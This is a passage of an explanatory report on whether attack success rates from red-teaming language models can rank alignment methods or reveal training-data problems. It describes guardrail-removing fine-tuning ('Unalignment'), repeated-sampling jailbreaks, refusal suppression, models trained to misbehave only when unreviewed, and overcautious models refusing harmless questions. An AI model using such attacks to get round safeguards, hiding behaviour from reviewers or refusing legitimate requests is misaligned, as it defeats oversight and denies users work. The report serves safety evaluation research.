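# Red-Teaming Results as Evidence about Alignment Methods and Training Data

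## What does it mean to judge alignment and training data by red teaming?

Red teaming an artificial intelligence (AI) model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful behaviour, to find or measure its weaknesses. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to decline dangerous requests. A red team looks for ways to get the dangerous answer anyway, and the developer can use the team's findings to repair the model.

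Some researchers want to use red-teaming results for more than finding what to repair in a model. *Language Model Unalignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) proposed also using them to compare the methods that developers use to make models safe, and to diagnose private, toxic or biased material in training data. In both cases, testers use a model's answers to draw conclusions about a training method, or about text they may never have read.

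### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights so that its output better matches the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. Developers first collect and clean their data, often filtering out some harmful content and duplicates. They then pre-train the model and put it through a set of shorter steps called post-training.

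In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model has absorbed a broad range of facts, styles and opinions, but it has had little or no training in how to behave as an assistant. The developer provides this training through instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses instruction data. This data consists of example requests, each paired with an answer for the model to imitate.

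Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better and the other worse. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, collected such pairs through red teaming. Their testers talked with a chatbot that offered two replies at each turn, and picked the more harmful one. One way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers as the human raters would, then train the language model to earn high scores. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly.

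These stages differ enormously in scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare complete view of the difference, because the Allen Institute for AI published the model family's training data as well as its weights. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe for the later stages, reports the size of the instruction and preference data.

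| Stage | Data that enters | Amount in the Olmo 3 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web text, academic papers and other documents | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Instruction tuning (SFT) | Requests with model answers | 2.1 million examples |
| Preference training (DPO) | Pairs of answers, better and worse | 150,000 pairs |

Real training runs are more complicated than the table shows. Between pre-training and SFT, Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that deliberately included some instruction data. After DPO they added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The order of stages also varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the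 end. One version of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. A label such as "DPO model" therefore leaves out much of how a model was trained.

Safety alignment is training meant to make a model decline harmful requests and avoid biased answers while staying useful. It does not have to be a separate training stage. A developer may add polite refusals to the instruction data, include preference pairs in which the safer answer is preferred, or do both.

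### Red teaming and the attack success rate

Definitions of red teaming broadly agree but leave the details open. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the term as fuzzy and says that to many people it means a group trying to "break" a model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and these varied widely. Testers included lay people hired online and licensed professionals, and they had thirty minutes in some exercises and two weeks in others. Some instructions listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others never defined harm.

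A probe is any test that someone runs on a model to learn about it. In a prompt-based test, the red team changes only what it types into the model. It may reword a request, wrap it in a story, or have a second language model write thousands of questions, as Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) did in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. In a weight-based test, the red team first alters the model itself, usually with a short further training run, and then asks its questions. This requires a copy of the weights or a developer service that lets customers train the model further.

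The argument for weight-based tests is that nobody can try every possible prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find by prompting is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that prompting could produce. Changing the weights may bring out behaviour that a prompt search missed. But changing them by further training can also create behaviour that was not there before, and the testers would then be studying the effects of their own training.

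Every red-team test needs a judge, a person or program that decides which responses count as harmful. Ganguli and colleagues asked the testers to rate their own success on a scale from 0 to 4, and Perez and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to spot offensive replies. Language models are now often used as judges. *ACTR* (2026), a study of safety across languages, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether each response fulfilled the malicious intent of the question.

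From the judge's verdicts comes the standard score, the attack success rate (ASR). In its basic form it is a simple fraction:

ASR = harmful responses ÷ harmful questions asked

Suppose a red team asks model A 200 harmful questions, and the judge marks 30 of the responses as harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30 ÷ 200 = 15%. Model B gives 12 harmful responses to the same questions, so its ASR is 6%. The calculation is the same when the questions invite biased answers instead of dangerous ones.

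Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the attack success rate, despite its name, usually counts goals rather than attacks. If the testers put each question to model A five times, they collect 1,000 responses but still have only 200 goals, so they must decide whether one harmful response in five is enough to count a goal as reached.

### Two inferences

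Readers might conclude from Model A's higher ASR in the example that its developer chose a worse way of making it safe. The full inference about methods is as follows.

1. Testers obtained harmful responses from model A more often than from model B.
2. The gap reflects a real difference in how readily the two models do harm.
3. Nothing except the safety-alignment method explains that difference.
4. Model B has kept at least as much utility as model A, utility being how well a model does ordinary, harmless tasks.

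Therefore, model A's alignment method is worse than model B's.

People tend to leave out the condition about utility. Without it, the best alignment method would be one that teaches a model to refuse everything, because such a model has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero even though it is useless. The gap between the two rates is real only if the test and the judge produce accurate estimates of comparable quantities.

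The premise that most needs support is that only the method explains the difference. Two finished models usually also differ in their pre-training data, their size and the order of their training stages, and any of these may affect the answers. Ability matters as well. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, describes some smaller models as "capability constrained". A model that cannot decode a disguised request will not comply with it, however poor its alignment. A fairer design would apply a different alignment method to each of two copies of one base model and run the same test on both. Even then, changing the method tends to change the data, because SFT learns from single answers and DPO from pairs. Outsiders cannot check any of this for most commercial models because, as the *International AI Safety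 Report 2026* observes, the public knows little about how developers build and safeguard their most advanced systems.

The inference about data starts from what a response contains. Perez and colleagues had an early version of it in 2022, when they suggested that a chatbot's offensive replies could point to examples worth removing from its training text. In premises:

1. Testers obtained a harmful response of a certain kind from the model, for instance a person's phone number or a racist generalisation.
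2. The test itself did not supply the content of that response.
3. The model could produce such a response only if its training data contained material of that kind.

Therefore, the training data contained such material.

The premise depends on the words "only if", but language models combine what they have learned and may produce a harmful answer from harmless material. In an example from Bhardwaj and Poria, a model that can explain the chemistry of making aspirin in factories may also be able to work out something about illegal drugs. A model may also produce a plausible phone number by chance. To support the premise, an investigator has to show that the response would have been very unlikely without the suspected material, which is hard without access to the training data or to a second model trained without that material.

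The premise that the test added nothing can also be false. A leading question can introduce a stereotype into the conversation, and a weight-based test may add more, since it often trains the model on harmful examples before the questions begin.

An investigator who correctly infers that a model's training data included something toxic has still learned very little, unless they can also say at which stage it came in and whether the training pushed the model towards it or away from it. The training data covers trillions of tokens of pre-training text, millions of instruction examples and a comparatively small set of preference pairs, and the remedy depends on which of them held the material. Preference data can contain harmful answers on purpose, as the worse answer in a pair.

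### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

Red teams have traditionally looked for examples of harmful responses. One response in which a chatbot gives dangerous instructions shows that the chatbot can do so, and Chouldechova and colleagues compare this sort of red teaming to an existence proof. It does not matter much how the testers found the example, whether their questions were a fair sample, or how many attempts failed first. Someone else can read the response, try to reproduce it, and judge whether it is harmful.

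Bullwinkel and colleagues write that, after finding a harmful response, their team often does not know how likely the same prompt or a similar one is to produce it again, why the prompt worked, or whether people with different ideas of harm would call the response harmful. They distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, which gives every model the same fixed set of questions, because benchmarks make models easy to compare while red teams can discover kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers.

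An attack success rate (ASR) is meant to turn red teaming into measurement, which requires more evidence than describing what happened. If model A gave 30 harmful responses and model B gave 12, those counts describe the test results. Saying that A would also do worse on harmful questions outside the test generalises from a sample. Saying that A is less safe, or that its alignment method is inferior, adds a judgement about what safety consists of and whether the ASR captures it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare these steps to those in a medical trial, where a higher survival rate among the patients studied does not by itself make a treatment better for everyone, or better once side effects and cost are considered.

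Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a measured harm rate depends jointly on the model, how testers sought the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the choice of questions. If any of the last four changes, the rate may change even though the model has not. A team with thirty minutes and a team with two weeks may each find a genuine failure, but their success rates should not be compared directly.

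People who use red teaming to measure harm must also interpret tests that find none, which people searching for examples can mostly ignore. Kaur calculates how much such a result means. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and testers send 520 independent prompts and get only harmless responses. The more harmful model would pass this test about 59% of the time and the safer one about 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.59 ÷ 0.77, or roughly 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally probable should now give the higher one a probability of about 44%, down only slightly from 50%. If the rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower that probability to about 7%. A test that finds no harm can therefore be strong evidence about common harms while providing almost none about rare ones.

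Inferring that one alignment method is worse than another requires this kind of measurement, because one bad answer from each of two models is not enough to rank them. An inference about training data can sometimes start from a single response if it is distinctive enough, such as a long private passage reproduced word for word. But a claim that a model learned a bias requires a pattern over many questions, because one prejudiced sentence may be an accident of sampling.

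## What did the experiment behind the idea find?

In October 2023, Rishabh Bhardwaj and Soujanya Poria of the Singapore University of Technology and Design briefly trained seven chatbots on harmful questions paired with full answers, then asked them harmful questions they had not seen. Before this training, the chatbots gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 9% of the questions. Afterwards, each gave harmful answers to at least 85%. Bhardwaj and Poria called the procedure Unalignment.

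These chatbots are now several generations old. Other researchers found the same weakness at the same time. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 91.8% for ChatGPT, and from 0.3% to 80% for a small model in Meta's Llama 2 family. They presented this as a danger of letting customers retrain models, while Bhardwaj and Poria wanted to use the same effect as a measurement tool.

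### What a good probe should do

According to Bhardwaj and Poria, a good probe works on any model (universality) and does not add, modify or delete anything the model knows (invariance).

They argued that prompt-based tests have invariance, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights, but lack universality. Their evidence came from ten models and 200 harmful questions. A prompt written for Anthropic's Claude models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 74% on Claude 1 and 2.4% on ChatGPT, while a role-play prompt had an ASR of 17% on Claude 1 and 72.8% on ChatGPT. Two testers who each knew only one of these prompts could have confidently ranked the two models in opposite orders.

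Even the 72.8% depends on which questions are counted. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (2023), by the same authors, reports the same figure after excluding questions that OpenAI's content filter had blocked. With those questions included, the rate was 61.5%.

Bhardwaj and Poria also distinguished between shallow and deep guardrails. A guardrail is shallow, or "superficial" in their wording, if a short fine-tune can break it while the model keeps its utility, and deep if it would survive the fine-tune. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses "shallow" differently, to mean alignment that mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's response.

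With a probe that was both universal and invariant, developers could compare alignment methods by checking which models' guardrails held. They could also treat a model's output after its guardrails failed as evidence about its training data.

### The models, the questions and the judge

Four of the seven chatbots were versions of Vicuna, an open model trained to imitate people's conversations with ChatGPT. Two were Llama-2-chat models, which Meta had also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on safety data. The last was the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. The study therefore included both models trained by imitation alone and models with preference training, which a comparison of alignment methods requires. In the names below, 7B and 13B mean 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

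The training set had 1,960 harmful questions with detailed answers. Bhardwaj and Poria did not give every model the same treatment:

- Vicuna-2-7B and both Llama-2-chat models went through the whole set once.
- Both Vicuna-1 models and Vicuna-2-13B also received 10,000 ordinary conversations, because Unalignment had reduced their utility.
- ChatGPT went through only 100 of the examples, three times.

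The authors tested 700 harmful questions from two existing collections. GPT-4 judged the responses, and the authors graded them themselves when it refused. In their earlier paper, GPT-4 had agreed with three human experts on more than 98% of 400 harmful questions and answers. That is good support for its judgments of harm, but the check did not cover bias.

The researchers wrote XEQUITEST, a set of 101 questions about politics (20), race (21), gender (20) and religion (40), to measure bias. The questions ask for opinions and preferences that the researchers believed a model should not have. Many ask the model to choose, for example between two politicians, or to estimate the probability that a person described in a scenario belongs to each of several religions.

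The table gives the counts of harmful and biased answers. The percentages come from dividing the counts by 700.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Biased answers before (of 101) | Biased answers after (of 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1-7B | 49 (7.0%) | 635 (90.7%) | 47 | 61 |
| Vicuna-1-13B | 31 (4.4%) | 650 (92.9%) | 65 | 66 |
| Vicuna-2-7B | 63 (9.0%) | 646 (92.3%) | 72 | 63 |
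| Vicuna-2-13B | 42 (6.0%) | 598 (85.4%) | 45 | 34 |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 3 (0.4%) | 655 (93.6%) | 11 | 75 |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 2 (0.3%) | 652 (93.1%) | 10 | 65 |
| ChatGPT | 19 (2.7%) | 615 (87.9%) | 12 | 57 |

The paper has some small inconsistencies. It reports 86.1% for Vicuna-2-13B, but its counts give 85.4%. Its baseline for ChatGPT on the same 200 questions is no harmful answers in the comparison of prompts but 15 in the results for Unalignment. These discrepancies don't matter next to a jump from 3% to 88%, but they make differences of a few points between models less reliable.

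### Could the probe rank alignment methods?

Before Unalignment, the four open Vicuna models together gave harmful answers to 6.6% of the harmful questions, and the two open Llama-2-chat models to 0.4%. Afterward, the rates were 90.3% and 93.4%. Because the models were treated unevenly, the slightly higher rate for Llama-2-chat is not good evidence that Meta's preference training is worse than plain imitation.

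The fairest comparison in the study is between Vicuna-2-7B and Llama-2-chat-7B, two chatbots trained in different ways from the same Llama 2 base model. Both received the same 1,960 examples, with nothing mixed in. Out of 700 questions, Vicuna-2-7B gave 63 harmful answers before the probe and 646 after it, while Llama-2-chat-7B gave 3 before and 655 after. The difference between them shrank from 60 answers to 9, and a difference of 9 could easily be chance.

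This could mean that both models had equally shallow guardrails, which would be a real finding. It could also mean that one model's guardrails were much harder to break, but the probe was strong enough to break both. We can't tell which explanation is right from a score near the maximum. If universality means a high success rate on every model, it makes it harder to rank the models, because ranking requires their scores to differ.

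The results of Qi and colleagues add to the doubt. They gave ChatGPT and Llama-2-chat-7B 100 harmful examples each, used their own 330 test questions and counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score. ChatGPT was more harmful, at 91.8% against 80% for Llama-2-chat-7B. In the Unalignment study, Llama-2-chat-7B was more harmful, at 93.6% against 87.9%. The two studies differed in the number of examples, the questions and the scoring, so we can't tell which one reversed the order.

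Bhardwaj and Poria varied the number of training examples for ChatGPT. One hundred were enough to break its guardrails, for less than $2. Using 1,000 worked better, but about 2,000 brought no further improvement. Testing all seven models this way would have been more useful for ranking them, since it could have shown whether some needed far more examples than others before their guardrails broke.

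Later work supports the idea that a weaker intervention can preserve differences. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of small models. They trained one model in each pair to misbehave only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and the other to behave well throughout. Ten prompt-based attacks produced the misbehaviour at indistinguishable rates in both models of a pair. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on open examples of the misbehaviour, updating only a random fraction of the weights.

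For most of the behaviours, updating 3 to 10% of the weights separated the models most clearly, because those with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than their partners. Neither model learned anything when the fraction was too small, and when it was too large, both learned the behaviour and the gap closed, much as it did in 2023. Kane and colleagues studied hidden behaviours rather than rival alignment methods, and they did not compare their technique with other audits under realistic conditions. Still, their experiments include a control model, which the Unalignment study lacked, that shows how much behaviour the fine-tuning can produce by itself.

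The 2023 results are therefore strong evidence that none of the seven models had guardrails that could withstand this training, but they provide very little evidence about which model was better aligned. Later weight-based benchmarks cover more methods and more kinds of retraining.

### Bias, or willingness to answer?

After Unalignment, biased answers rose from 11 to 75 for Llama-2-chat-7B and from 12 to 57 for ChatGPT, both of which had usually refused before. Bhardwaj and Poria concluded that Unalignment had exposed biases hidden by the guardrails.

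A rise in the count can come about in two ways, because the share of biased answers is a product:

biased answers ÷ questions = (answers given ÷ questions) × (biased answers ÷ answers given)

Suppose Llama-2-chat-7B had answered only 11 questions before the probe and 75 after it, and every answer was biased. Its count of biased answers would have risen almost sevenfold, even though the share of its answers that were biased had not changed. Bhardwaj and Poria did not report how many questions each model answered, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the increase came only from a greater willingness to answer.

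The wording of the questions makes this more serious. A model asked to choose between two politicians expresses a preference the authors think it should not have whichever one it picks, so the only safe response is not to choose. Another sample question is about which of two jobs people most commonly associate with men, and a model could report that stereotype accurately without endorsing it. In one published answer, ChatGPT assigned probabilities to seven racial categories that add up to 1.8 instead of 1, which is hard to interpret as a settled belief.

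Research has found that forced-choice questions change how models respond. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models 62 political propositions, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The ten included the version of ChatGPT and the two Llama-2-chat models that Bhardwaj and Poria had tested. With no instruction to pick an option, ChatGPT never gave a valid answer, while Llama-2-chat-7B gave one for 6.5% of the propositions and Llama-2-chat-13B for 45.2%. When the researchers added wording that demanded a choice, ChatGPT complied for at least 80.6% of the propositions.

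In a sample of 100 invalid answers from all ten models, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 refused to answer. The forced answers were unstable. A slightly newer version of ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions when Röttger and colleagues made small changes to how they asked for its opinion. A single forced answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model would say in response to an ordinary question.

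The same pattern appears outside politics. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), when the prompt did not force an answer, Llama-2 7B refused 61% of the items in a task about offensive language, and Llama-2 13B refused 74%.

One remedy is to suppress refusal and then look only at how the answers are distributed. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) did this without retraining. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusal and removed it while the model was running. Each of their questions asked the model to pick one of ten demographic groups. Llama-2-chat-7B gave valid answers to about 20% of the questions before the pattern was removed and 100% afterward. The researchers then measured the gap between how often it picked the most and least frequently chosen groups.

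By this measure, Llama-2-chat-7B was the fairest of the Llama models they tested. Its gaps were mostly small, although its choices, like those of all ten models in the study, were still more uneven than chance would explain. In the Unalignment study, it gave the most biased answers of any model. The two studies used different questions, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they fit the suspicion that XEQUITEST mostly detected that a cautious model had started to answer. Himelstein and colleagues did confirm the more modest claim that refusals can hide uneven preferences.

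Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, reported separately how often seven recent models refused and what share of their answers were stereotyped when they did answer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had to allocate authority or resources between social groups, it refused 23% of the time and made the stereotyped choice in every case it answered. When it completed sentences, it refused less than 2% of the time and 57% of its answers were stereotyped. A single count like XEQUITEST's would have mixed the two measures together.

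The Vicuna-2 models' bias counts fell, from 72 to 63 and from 45 to 34. Bhardwaj and Poria explained that Vicuna-2 had never had safety alignment, so the probe had no guardrail to remove. That would explain unchanged counts, but not lower ones. With only 101 questions, each fall could be chance. If it was not, the probe had changed the answers instead of uncovering them.

### Did the probe add harm of its own?

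Bhardwaj and Poria anticipated the objection that their training might have put the harm into the models. They first replied that the training was too light to do this. They trained the open models on each example once, and fewer than 2% of the test questions closely resembled a training question. None of the training was meant to teach bias, so they regarded XEQUITEST as a test of what the model already contained.

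Their second reply was that utility had barely changed. They ran three benchmarks on the six open models: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods; MMLU, an exam in many subjects; and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The average score fell by 0.4 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on HellaSwag. They reported an average rise of 0.16 points on MMLU, but the six scores they printed show an average fall of about half a point. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. Llama-2-chat-13B, for example, fell by 4.9 points on HellaSwag.

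They also checked whether the models were inventing answers by having the harmful responses rated for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The average was 9.62 after Unalignment and 8.90 with the role-play prompt. They took this as a sign that Unalignment had not made the models hallucinate.

These replies make it unlikely that the models learned most of the knowledge in their harmful answers from 100 or even 1,960 examples, which could not have covered so many new questions. But invariance requires more than a model's knowledge. General benchmarks would not detect a new tendency to take sides on political or religious questions, and later experiments have shown that narrow fine-tuning can create misbehaviour. The helpfulness ratings are even weaker evidence, because the training answers were long and detailed, and a model that has learned to write that way may sound helpful when it is wrong.

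The paper's own remarks also count against invariance. About 2,000 examples had no more effect on ChatGPT than 1,000, and the paper suggests that Unalignment with that many examples may change the model's internal properties more than it uncovers hidden harm. Yet the study used 1,960 examples on all six open models. Those models saw the examples once and ChatGPT saw them three times, so the amounts are not equivalent, but the study included no test that could distinguish uncovering harm from teaching it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, a theoretical paper from 2026, formally defines this distinction between bringing out abilities and adding them.

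Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on an ordinary, harmless instruction set raised ChatGPT's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2-chat-7B's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Retraining of any kind may therefore cause some of the effect seen in a weight-based test. A control group of models fine-tuned on the same number of harmless examples would have shown how much.

Prompt-based tests may not be invariant either, at least for bias. Himelstein and colleagues ran one automated prompt attack twice, with the same training data, and found clearly different patterns of bias in the same models. The attack did not change the models' weights, but it still affected which groups they favoured.

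### The claim about training data

Bhardwaj and Poria did not inspect any training data. They hoped that XEQUITEST would reveal biases from pre-training data, instruction data or ineffective safety alignment, but a count of biased answers cannot show which of these sources a bias came from. They proposed diagnosing data by red teaming but did not demonstrate it.

The results allow a rough check of whether biased answers after the probe mainly reflected pre-training data. Vicuna-2 and Llama-2-chat share Meta's Llama 2 base models, and therefore the same pre-training data. If the biased answers mainly reflected that data, models of the same size should have similar counts. The 7B models gave 63 and 75 biased answers, which is fairly close, but the 13B models gave 34 and 65. Ordinary conversations were added to Vicuna-2-13B's training, which may have lowered its count. If so, the probe's own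 training data affected a result meant to reveal something about pre-training.

Llama-2-chat and ChatGPT may also have picked up traits from Vicuna-1-7B, which had written the harmful answers in the training set. The two models learned to comply by imitating those answers. An investigator who found a distinctive phrase or assumption in their responses would have to rule out Vicuna as its source before attributing it to Meta's or OpenAI's data.

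The authors soon found another use for unaligned models. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used them to repair chatbots that had lost some of their safety through ordinary fine-tuning. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of the original aligned model and called the difference a safety vector. They then added half of it to the damaged model:

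repaired weights = damaged weights + 0.5 × (aligned weights − unaligned weights)

On existing safety tests, the repair cut the average rate of harmful responses from 18.6% to 5.1% for models with light fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models with full fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues treated the unaligned model as an estimate of the chatbot before safety alignment. In the 2023 paper, Unalignment was expressly not meant to recover that earlier model, because alignment may make irreversible changes. The repair works well enough without an exact recovery, but diagnosing the original training data would require much stronger evidence that the unaligned model resembles the earlier one.

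## When does a lower attack success rate mean better alignment?

The two retraining experiments of 2023 ranked ChatGPT and Llama-2-chat-7B in opposite orders, but both rankings could be correct because the tests differed and may have measured different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this problem affects much of the published work on red teaming. They treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying quantity. A lower ASR is evidence of a safer model only if the two models' ASRs accurately estimate comparable quantities.

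### What an ASR estimates

Three choices determine the quantity behind an ASR:

- The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful. A judge only approximates this definition.
- The distribution of goals is the wider population of harmful requests that the test questions stand for.
- The conditions cover what the testers may do and know, such as how many attempts they get and whether they developed their attack on the model they are testing.

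The ASR then estimates how likely testers working under those conditions are to achieve a goal drawn from that population. In Chouldechova and colleagues' medical analogy, ignoring differences in these conditions or goals is like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Adding more patients would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers measure different things.

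Giving both models the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. If one developer had trained its model on the test questions, the test would measure memory in that model and caution in the other. Testers can also sometimes use different tests. For example, they could compare English and French versions of a chatbot using different questions, provided that both sets used the same definition of harm.

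According to the framework, which covers prompt-based tests, attacks on a model's weights need a different setup. But the same reasoning applies to the 2023 experiments, since an ASR measured after 100 harmful training examples reflects different conditions from one measured after 1,960.

### The number of attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

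1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A tester who asked once would almost always record a safe response, while one who asked 392 times and counted any success would almost always record a harmful one.

The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Huang, Gupta and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama-2-chat-13B and 0.31 for an established rival. Their attack varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. For each question, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring program picked the one that looked most harmful. The rival attack got one response per question. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from these two numbers which attack is more effective.

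They then reran part of the experiment on the 7B and 13B models, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 questions under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at around 0.2, except under the most random settings. When they counted a question as a success if any of the 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of a harmful response for many questions, but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, and over many attempts even a small chance makes at least one harmful response likely.

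Repeating the same question also did well compared with more elaborate attacks. The researchers put 160 unmodified questions to Llama-2-chat-7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one response judged harmful for 83% of them. An earlier study that used the same questions and also allowed about 50 attempts reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

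The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model A always gives a harmful answer to 25% of the questions and never to the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of giving one on each attempt at any question. With one attempt per question, A's ASR is 25% and B's is 10%. With ten attempts, A's stays at 25% and B's rises to about 65%. B is therefore safer with a user who asks once, but A is safer with one who keeps trying.

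*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published attacks, allowing each the same number of responses from the target model per request. The 200 requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, an attack in which a second language model refines the prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five responses. Best-of-N, which keeps trying random variations, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 responses, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% against 91.5% for TAP.

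He et al. wanted to rank attacks, but their results also show that models are hard to rank. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of three OpenAI models within 100 responses.

| Attack | GPT-4o | The two gpt-oss models |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54.5% | 92.0% and 71.0% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 58.0% and 22.5% |

GPT-4o would seem the safest of the three models to a tester who used only Best-of-N and the least safe to one who used only TAP. Equal budgets make a comparison fairer, but its result may not hold for other attacks. A claim that one alignment method is more robust than another should be based on results from several kinds of attack or be explicitly limited to the attack tested.

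He and colleagues recommend reporting the ASR as a curve over every budget up to the limit. Their budget leaves out the length and price of responses and the human work of writing an attack, and the study did not cover attacks spread over a longer conversation.

### Questions and attacks that favour one model

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that many of the 160 questions in the resampling experiment were harmless, although the questions' creators had written ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies forbid. One question asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, two were clearly acceptable and seven were borderline. Several questions asked only whether the model was able to do something, so "yes" counted as a harmful answer. Even without an attack, the models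 that the questions' creators tested gave supposedly harmful answers to 31% to 52% of the questions, and to more than 80% in some categories.

Such questions bias a comparison of alignment methods in favor of overcautious models. If 40 out of 200 questions are harmless, answering them sensibly adds 20 percentage points to a model's ASR. A model that refuses anything to do with sex or politics avoids this increase and looks better aligned. Ordinary utility benchmarks may not reveal the difference, because exams and common-sense puzzles seldom resemble the harmless questions that an overcautious model refuses.

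Even a benchmark made up only of truly harmful questions needs a sensible mix of topics. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, cites a collection of real chatbot conversations in which sexual content accounted for about 5.9% of queries and self-harm for 0.05%. A benchmark with equal numbers of questions on both topics weights them equally. If one alignment method works better on the first topic and another on the second, the weights determine which method has the lower overall attack success rate. Weighting by frequency alone would neglect severity, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm.

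Testers can also favour one model by accident when they develop their attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium. Their rules exclude any model that helped to create the attacks, but after the run they discovered that one of the eight, Qwen2.5-7B, had helped to write the prompts for one attack and choose the settings for others. They kept it in the results and warned that its score might look worse than it should. An alignment method could also look worse than it should against a rival if testers refined their attacks on a model trained with that method and then used them on both.

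A low ASR can also come from inability. In the MLCommons results, three large models gave fewer harmful responses under attack than when testers asked the same questions plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the disguised requests, that the judge may not have understood disguised answers, or that the models may have recognised the form of the attack and refused. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, and only the last is a kind of safety. They noticed the anomaly because they had tested every model with and without attacks; the ASR alone would have looked like evidence of safety.

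Testers who attack a commercial product may also be testing defences outside the model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of several leading models. They found 63 combinations that worked on more than 75% of the harmful goals in at least one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity, for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are good evidence about the products, but they cannot show how much of the resistance came from safety alignment, because the developers of hosted models usually add other defences, such as filters that screen requests and answers.

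### How judge errors distort the rate

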